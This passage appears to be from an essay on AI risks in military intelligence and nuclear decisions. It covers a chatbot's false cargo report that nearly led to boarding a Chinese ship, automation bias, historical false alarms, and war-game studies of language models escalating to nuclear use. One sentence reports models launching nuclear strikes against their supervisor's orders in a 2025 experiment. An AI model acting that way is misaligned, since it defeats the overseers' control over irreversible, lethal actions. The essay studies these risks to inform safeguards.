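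Safety work may also do more than delay. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety research produces lasting knowledge, so each month of it lowers the danger from all later and stronger systems. In a similar model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a year of research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it was, so three equally productive years would bring it below 5 per cent. But the figure is an assumption, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Both models are also about losing control of AI, and knowing how to prevent that might do little against a false sensor reading.

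Another reader in the online discussion noticed that the paper overlooks pausing AI development, the main safety measure that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others propose. The premise that safety measures lead to a higher first fall holds for chalk, but not for persuading the climber to stop at four feet and come down.

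## How a false AI output can set off military action

An AI system that controls no weapons may still lead military commanders towards a catastrophic action if they believe a false statement it makes. In spring 2026, during the United States' war with Iran, a chatbot's wrong answer about a ship's cargo brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese vessel. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

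### The Chinese ship

An analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) from government databases, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports this, citing CNN.

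In response to the report, commanders began planning to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, which drew on four sources. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation, when they learned that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

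CNN did not name its four sources, and no official has confirmed the story on the record. A Pentagon official told the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the department was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence, but would not discuss the incident. Beijing had not commented when Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) appeared. The outline of the story is probably right, since four people described it and the Pentagon did not deny it, but the details could easily change if investigators publish their own account.

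CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. The ship's actual cargo, which CNN also could not find out, matters more. If it was high-grade pumps or machine tools, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, the chatbot misjudged the cargo in a way that a human analyst might also have. If it was furniture, the chatbot made up the nuclear link. Press reports mostly call the error a "hallucination", a fluent output with no basis in fact, which describes the second case much better than the first.

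It is also unclear how close the two countries came to war. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source. Several more things would have had to go wrong for a boarding to lead to war, such as a fight on deck, deaths, and a Chinese military response that the United States then answered.

In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks until the governments agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. Inspectors found no such chemicals, and China was furious, but no shots were fired. This precedent is reassuring, but the Yinhe crisis left weeks for diplomacy, whereas in 2026 the Americans were planning an armed boarding in the middle of a war. The 2026 incident is decent evidence that a chatbot's error can put armed forces in motion against a nuclear-armed state,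 but much weaker evidence about what would have happened next.

### How an error gains authority

The analyst knew that the false answer came from a chatbot. Putting it into a standard report added no evidence and apparently hid its origin, which was the best reason to doubt it. The familiar format seems to have made the analysis look like conventional intelligence, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. A commander who receives such a report can reasonably suppose that a trained person has weighed the sources.

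Each later reader of a false report has the same reason to trust it, plus the fact that earlier readers raised no objection. Suppose the report passes through three people, each of whom would have a 50 per cent chance of spotting the error if they examined the evidence from scratch. It would get past all three 12.5 per cent of the time. If instead each assumes that somebody earlier has checked it, reads it quickly, and has only a 10 per cent chance of spotting the error, it would get past all three about 73 per cent of the time. The organisation still formally has three reviewers, and none of them has behaved unreasonably, because no intelligence service could function if everybody rechecked everything.

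The mixture of sources probably made this worse. Intelligence officers ask how many independent sources support a claim. When a chatbot combines public records with secret intercepts, the two can seem to corroborate each other, even if neither mentions nuclear components and the chatbot merely inferred the link. Readers can discover this only by checking the original material, which classification rules may prevent many of them from seeing.

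People in the intelligence world already knew these tools were unreliable. Two years before the ship incident, Fortune (2024) reported that Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, thought it best to treat generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend". That is sensible advice, but people further up the chain can follow it only if someone tells them that AI was used. CNN's sources, cited in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed services had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when identifying and selecting targets.

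### Automation bias

Automation bias, which psychologists described long before chatbots, is people's tendency to trust an automated system's output too much. It leads them to follow bad advice from the machine (errors of commission) and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag (errors of omission). Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls the ship incident an apparent textbook example of this bias; if so, it was an error of commission.

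*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports a classic experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. The gauges were always accurate. Half of the students also had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases.

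Officers have professional experience that students lack, but such experience does not seem to remove the problem, since Mosier and colleagues found both kinds of error among airline pilots in a simulator. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a more recent experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Some then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more.

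The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the result doesn't show how often a trained analyst would defer to a machine. But it suggests that a short introductory course could leave military users more credulous than no course would. Neither experiment tested a language model, which can give plausible reasons for its answer. Those reasons might make a wrong answer more convincing than a warning light, or they might give a careful reader something to check.

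### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that old data was the likely cause and that questions remain about the Maven Smart System, command-and-control software made by Palantir. According to press reports summarised by Newswav, Maven uses classified satellite and surveillance data to suggest and prioritise targets.

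The strike and its toll are well established. Bloomberg, in an article Keating cites, reported that the school was one of 1,000 targets US forces hit that day in a barrage that Maven made possible. It is much less clear whether Maven proposed the school as a target, or how carefully anyone reviewed the target. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, cited both Minab and the ship when they asked for investigations in September. The material they released does not independently establish either failure, as IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out.

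The military had missed a note identifying the building as a school, according to The Decoder. If that is right, somebody in the organisation had the correct information, but the decision was made without it. Minab would then be a different kind of failure from the ship, because the chatbot produced a new falsehood, whereas the targeting data was probably out of date. A model that never hallucinated would have prevented the error about the ship but could still have repeated the one at Minab.

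Palantir responded with upgrades meant to make Maven re-examine the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. That should help if Maven uses newer or different information, but re-examining the same old records will give the same answer.

In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. US officials said the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Several checks that should have caught the mistake failed together because they relied on databases that still listed the embassy at its old address, which it had left about three years earlier. Many people in China have never believed the US explanation. Such errors are dangerous partly because the victim may think the attack was deliberate.

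Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Project Maven, blames Minab on people. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reports. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the jobs. Commanders may be to blame for not checking their intelligence, but they also had fewer specialists who knew how to check it.

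Long target lists also make careful review harder. Half an hour of scrutiny for each of 1,000 targets takes 500 hours of expert work. Planners may have done that work in the weeks before the war, so the school was not necessarily approved in a hurry. But once fighting starts and the list has to grow every day, reviewers have less time for each new target.

### Did the safeguard work?

There is a strong case that the safeguards worked in the ship incident, because people found the error before anyone boarded. The Maritime Executive concludes that the episode was "merely a misuse of resources". Armed forces review operations before they carry them out because early reports are often wrong. Assembling aircraft and a boarding team also takes time, and officials used some of that time to check again.

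Critics reply that the check came very late and that luck played a part. CNN's sources support the first point. The second is harder to assess because it isn't known why officials looked again. The rules may have required a fresh review before any boarding, in which case the last safeguard worked after the earlier ones had failed. But if officials looked again only because one sceptical officer happened to question the report, they might miss the next false one.

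In either case, a single success is weak evidence that the checks are reliable. A system that catches 99 per cent of such errors was only about twice as likely to catch this one as a system that catches half of them. Known cases may also overstate how often the checks work, because a false report that officials miss may never come to light, especially if it leads to a strike in a place that nobody can inspect afterwards. The most useful part of the senators' request may therefore be the question of whether other serious failures have gone undisclosed.

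The risk also grows with the number of decisions. The Pentagon official told Europa Press that the US military assesses hundreds of potential threats every day. If it assessed 300 a day, and one in 1,000 assessments led to a false alarm that passed every check, there would be about 110 such false alarms a year. Nearly all of them would do no great harm, but one involving a Chinese ship could.

### Bad intelligence before AI

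Sceptics can also say that none of this is new, and they are largely right. The Yinhe and Belgrade embassy incidents closely resemble the cases of the ship and the school, and neither involved a chatbot. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American fighter for a Houthi cruise missile and shot it down after a series of failures. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reconstructs those failures from the Navy's investigation.

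Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, accepts this point but still worries. She told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't explain their uncertainty or even ask where their data came from. But she thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on.

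Quantity may matter even more than confidence. If AI assistance halves the share of reports that are false but lets analysts write ten times as many, the number of false reports rises fivefold, and the same senior staff have to catch them. Agreement between two analysts working separately is also a much weaker safeguard against error if both asked the same chatbot.

AI can also reduce errors. Fortune describes a project on Chinese fentanyl trafficking, run before the chatbot boom, in which AI-assisted analysis of unclassified data far outperformed analysis by humans alone. Software might well have detected that a building on a target list had become a school. Judging the overall effect would require comparing the rate of serious errors in reports written with and without AI, and the Pentagon has published no such comparison. The sceptics are right that the danger is old, but AI could still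 increase it, and the current push for speed gives some reason to think it will, at least for a few years.

### What a human in the loop can and cannot do

The standard answer to all these risks is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a machine's recommendation before it takes effect. This rule has limits, but it adds safety because people know things that are missing from the machine's data and tend to fail in different ways from software. They also slow the process down, and a court or an electorate can hold them responsible. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's missile warning to be false.

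But humans were involved at every stage of the ship incident. An analyst asked the question, officers read the report, commanders planned the operation, and no machine had authority to act. The rule controls only the last step, and the error had entered long before then. The Arms Control Association fears that AI could create the same false confidence when used in the sensors and intelligence that feed nuclear decisions.

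Human approval can also become a formality. Keating cites a report in the magazine *+972* that, in the early days of the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military disputes this account and says the system is only a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the magazine is right, human approval made little difference to the outcome.

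Speed also makes the rule harder to follow. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate its output. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had launched a strategy to "unleash experimentation" with military AI and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". A month later, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Hegseth's supporters have a serious argument that a slower military could lose to a faster one. The Chinese scholar Shen Yi, quoted by Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, grants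 that AI shortens analysis but warns against putting speed before verification. Feng's article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in publicizing an American embarrassment, but the warning closely resembles that of the American senators.

Coons and Reed introduced a bill in June to require human safeguards for defence AI (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026). In September, they and Warner asked for standards that would keep every AI-generated error out of circulated intelligence. No human analyst has ever met such a standard, so it would be more realistic to require that reports mark which claims came from an AI system and link them to the original evidence. Before an operation against another nuclear power, someone who has not seen the chatbot's conclusion could also read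 the manifest and say what they think is on board.

Commanders could also measure how well their reviewers perform. Airport security services project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether screeners notice them. An intelligence command could insert false reports into an exercise and count how many the reviewers miss. That count would measure their performance much better than the results of a single week in the Middle East, which could depend on luck.

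All of this takes time, and delay can also be dangerous. If the ship really had been carrying nuclear components, a long review might have let it deliver them. But a cargo ship takes days to reach port, and a navy can follow it in the meantime, whereas an officer who sees a warning of incoming missiles has only minutes to check it.

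## AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no other official has to agree. The president may have only a few minutes to decide, relying on information from sensors, computers and officers. As far as is publicly known, no country lets an AI system give the order. But an AI system could contribute to a launch by giving a person who can order one false information about an attack or a poor set of options.

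### From sensor to order

The American system is the best documented. If another state fired missiles at the United States, these would be the main steps:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rockets' exhaust, usually within a minute or so of launch.
2. Radars on the ground pick up the missiles several minutes later, once they have risen above the horizon.
3. Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, compare the two kinds of evidence and state how confident they are that the attack is real.
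4. Senior commanders brief the president on an emergency call. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a briefcase with prepared attack options.
5. The president chooses an option and proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends a short coded order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.

Crews can launch land-based missiles within a few minutes of receiving the order, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

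A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If it takes ten minutes to detect the attack, assess it and reach the president, and another ten to send the order and launch, the president has about ten minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 15 minutes or less, which could leave no time to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

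This deadline applies only if the president wants to launch the land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate later, so a president who doubts a warning can wait. Waiting is risky because the attack might kill the president or cut off communication with the submarines. But part of the time pressure comes from policy, so a government could reduce it without new technology.

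### Where AI comes in

Early-warning systems already rely on a good deal of automation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American systems that detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, while human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to assess, from an object's speed, shape and altitude, whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

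Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They revisit that argument in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), and now think nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some progress continues, for example in protecting nuclear communications from hackers.

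When a president receives a nuclear warning, weeks of ordinary intelligence reports about the other side's troop movements and intentions also affect how plausible an attack seems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points out that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, all of which could influence how leaders interpret a warning. A chatbot that summarises intelligence for a general may therefore affect a nuclear decision even if nobody thinks of it as part of the nuclear system.

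AI could also help staff draft and compare the options a leader sees, or it could control an automated retaliation system. Researchers have done the most experiments on the use of AI to prepare options, and automated retaliation has a Cold War precedent.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated such an attack for tests and training had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that the stations had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

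On 3 June 1980, displays at American command posts showed two incoming missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, different command posts had different figures, and the sensors showed no attack. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles to test the lines to the command posts, and the faulty chip sometimes replaced a zero with a two.

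Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so the claim that he alone prevented a war is too strong.

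In all three cases, people could check the computer's output against something independent of the faulty component, such as raw sensor data, a different type of sensor, or their own idea of what an attack would look like. An AI system that combined all the data into one assessment might remove these checks. In 1980 the erratic numbers were a sign of a fault, and software designed to produce a clean summary might have smoothed them out. The 1979 alarm was more convincing because people had written the simulation to look realistic, and language models are also very good at producing realistic text about things that have not happened.

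People caught these three errors, but that does not show they will catch the next one. If they had missed one, few people would be left to study the failure. The timing of false alarms also matters more than their number, and none of these three came during a war between the superpowers.

### The case that AI would reduce false alarms

Some past false alarms were caused by faulty equipment, and better software might prevent future ones. According to Agahi, software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, look for unusual patterns that suggest a broken sensor, and help operators rule out objects that are not missiles. A good program might have recognised the reflected sunlight that set off a false alarm in 1983.

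Agahi also points out that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on the political and military context. In January 1995, Russian radar operators correctly detected a large rocket off Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew, and the alert went to Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. A system that could find the Norwegian notice might have helped, but more accurate detection would not have.

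Training data is also a problem. States often test missiles, so software can learn what a missile looks like from many real launches. But engineers have no examples of a nuclear missile attack, so they have to use simulations to train or test a system to recognise one.

How far a leader should trust a warning depends on how likely an attack was before the warning. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm is about 99 per cent likely to be false. In a severe crisis, when the chance is one in 1,000, the same alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, an alarm on a quiet day would still be about 91 per cent likely to be false. Petrov was therefore right to consider whether an attack made sense. For the same reason, a false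 intelligence report that makes a crisis look worse could make a later sensor error much more dangerous.

The risk of a mistaken launch is roughly the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that somebody acts on one. If AI cuts false alarms by a factor of ten, the risk falls unless people become more than ten times as likely to act on each one. Automation bias gives some reason to expect that people will trust a system more when it is nearly always right, but nobody has measured how much more in this setting.

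A state could limit this problem by using AI only to cast doubt on warnings. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique of a recent war-game experiment, similarly suggests allowing AI systems to de-escalate a crisis but never to start or escalate one. Such a system might dismiss a real attack. That would be terrible, but the submarines could still retaliate, whereas nobody could undo a launch made in response to a false alarm.

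### Language models as national leaders

Researchers cannot observe leaders taking AI advice in a real nuclear crisis, so they have put language models into simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment. In each simulation, copies of the same model played eight fictional nations that interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day the nations chose from 27 kinds of action, from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in total.

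GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.13 to 0.21 per cent of their actions, depending on the scenario. Even at these low rates, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation in the neutral scenario, which began with no conflict. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions. It once justified an attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results.

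Later models did not clearly do better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models. In the experiment, some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not eliminate the problem.

In the most widely reported experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the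 announced intention.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, and all-out nuclear war occurred three times. The models never chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender, even when losing badly. Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and lost every open-ended game it played against another model. With a time limit, it used them in every game and won three quarters of the time.

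Much of this depends on the game's rules. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Payne also included accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. According to the online critique, accidents could only escalate the conflict, and they happened 46 times. They caused two of the three all-out wars by replacing a less extreme action that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war.

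The 95 per cent figure is also a share of games rather than of decisions. The average game had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions for the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 10 per cent chance of involving nuclear use, about 96 per cent of such games would include nuclear use. The models' decisions were not independent, but the example shows how a fairly low rate per decision can produce a very high rate per game. The result is still a cause for concern, because a real crisis can also involve many decisions, and a single nuclear strike would do great harm.

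### Different rules, different rates

Two studies from August 2026 give very different figures for how often language models choose a nuclear strike in tests. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one decision in what the prompt called an academic game. The model advised a state with nuclear weapons whose opponent had none and could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. The test had 30 runs for each combination of four languages and three scenarios, in which the adviser's side was losing, level or already winning. Four of the models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every combination.

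Some other models' answers changed with the language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a separate test using the English prompt, telling the model to reason in English raised the launch rate to 93 per cent, while telling it to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, with its emphasis on victims, may explain the difference. That is plausible but hard to check without access to the training data. The practical problem is that an instruction unrelated to the military situation more than doubled the launch rate.

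In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked many more questions, each of them simpler. The study is from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied which country the model was advising and how the prompt described the stakes. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force.

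No model chose nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of those answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. On average, models chose either nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference might reflect the two states' real policies, so Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. The models' inconsistency is harder to defend. A model gave the same answer in all five runs of a question only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

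All three of the 2026 experiments included GPT-5.2, which chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of the multiple-choice answers, in 17 per cent of Payne's open-ended games and all of those with deadlines, and in 93 to 100 per cent of runs under each of Touchent's conditions. These are percentages of different things (answers, games and runs), but the gap is too large for that to fully explain it. It makes little sense to ask how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons without specifying the rules, the prompt and the alternatives.

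### What a simulated leader can show

We can't estimate the likelihood of a real nuclear war from these experiments. No real lives were at stake, the games often rewarded escalation, and in the multiple-choice test the models could not consult allies or ask for more information. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide data about language models but very little about human leaders. They think the escalation is unsurprising because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down. States also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely become training data.

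If Panda and Reddie are right, the same bias could affect a model that only gives advice. Suppose a staff officer asks the model for five options in a crisis and four involve threats. The leader is still free to choose, but from a list that leans towards escalation. Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of the 2024 experiment, says in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* that it is "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation".

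Rivera and colleagues report that people in comparable war games tend to be more cautious than the models in their study were. But none of the three 2026 experiments gave human players the same choices or measured whether AI advice changed a human decision, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Putting experienced officials through a simulated crisis, some with AI advice and some without, would be much more informative than running another tournament between models.

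The strongest result so far is that the advice is inconsistent. An adviser who recommends a nuclear threat one day and not the next, given the same facts, is unreliable, and a user who asks only once would not notice the inconsistency.

### Would any state give AI launch authority?

Payne himself told reporters that he did not think anyone was realistically giving machines control of nuclear weapons. Leaders have good reasons not to, since a software fault could destroy their own country, and a ruler who has spent decades concentrating power is unlikely to give up the most extreme form of it.

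The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision to launch with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the system monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear attack. If it also lost contact with the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level officer, so a person still took the last step. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later argued that it could make leaders feel less pressure to act on a doubtful warning, because they would be sure of retaliation. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want the United States to build a similar system to deter attacks on Washington.

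Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about automation for offense. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are usually hard to believe, because carrying them out would be suicidal. Automatic launch could make them more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British members of parliament and the general public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on countries that come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down.

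This incentive weakens the claim that no state would ever automate a launch. But answering a survey is very different from governing during an invasion. Russia would also have to convince NATO that the machine existed and that nobody in Moscow could switch it off, and then accept the risk of the machine launching during any false alarm. The claim still seems mostly right about today's governments, but less certain to hold for a future government that fears a surprise attack or wants to win by intimidation.

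### Pledges of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel, which does not officially admit to having such weapons, and North Korea.

The best-known pledge came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to a White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, both accepted "the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) says the statement eased concern that major powers might automate launch decisions and showed that they could agree on the subject at all. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step that leaves much work to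 do.

Progress since then has been slow. Neither government's official summary of Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 mentioned technology issues, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes. AI was on the agenda when Xi visited the White House in September, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

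The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement, but requiring humans to be "involved" may be weaker than requiring human "control". Humans were involved throughout the incident with the Chinese ship, for example. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Even a clear promise would be hard to check, because no state is likely to let a rival inspect its nuclear command software.

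New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) still suggests that states may find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear questions. That could be true, since states can promise not to automate launches without giving up any weapons.

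### Errors that come before the decision

A state could keep every one of these pledges and still launch because of an AI error. The president would receive a false warning, consider it, choose an option and give the order. The alarm of 1979 also began with a computer error in a system that left the decision to humans. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that people need it to keep up.

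Research on military AI supports looking beyond the launch decision. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions. They consider autonomous weapons unlikely to cause one in the near term, but see much more potential for one from the combination of AI and nuclear weapons. They also note that AI systems for intelligence or logistics might contribute indirectly.

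An AI system could also cause a real event that leaders misread. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese security experts that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. In that case the sensors would be working properly, and leaders would be mistaken about who caused the interference and why.

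This reply to the objection is sound, but it doesn't show that such a launch is likely. A false report would lead to a launch only if satellite and radar data didn't expose it, an attack already seemed plausible, and the report persuaded a leader not to wait. A chatbot's error about a ship had to pass fewer checks. The danger grows if one AI system or several copies of one model summarize the intelligence, interpret the sensor data and draft the options, because one flaw could then affect all three tasks.

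The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, in which independent reviewers periodically examine how its weapons might be used by accident, through misjudgement or without authority. The reviewers would need to find out where AI already affects nuclear decisions, including in systems that nobody labels as nuclear. They could no longer assume that a system will behave as its designers intended, or that engineers can test it fully. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into working safeguards.

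Commanders could keep at least one route from the sensors to the president that bypasses AI, so that officers can still compare raw data, as they did during the 1979 false alarm. Marking claims that came from an AI system and planting false reports in exercises would help warning centres as much as intelligence commands. Governments could also plan to wait until an attack has hit before responding to a doubtful warning, which would give the president more time than any software could.

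Rivals would struggle to verify most of these measures, but verification isn't necessary. A state that avoids launching by mistake protects itself as well as its enemies, so it has reason to adopt the measures even if no other state does.

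## AI help with biological weapons

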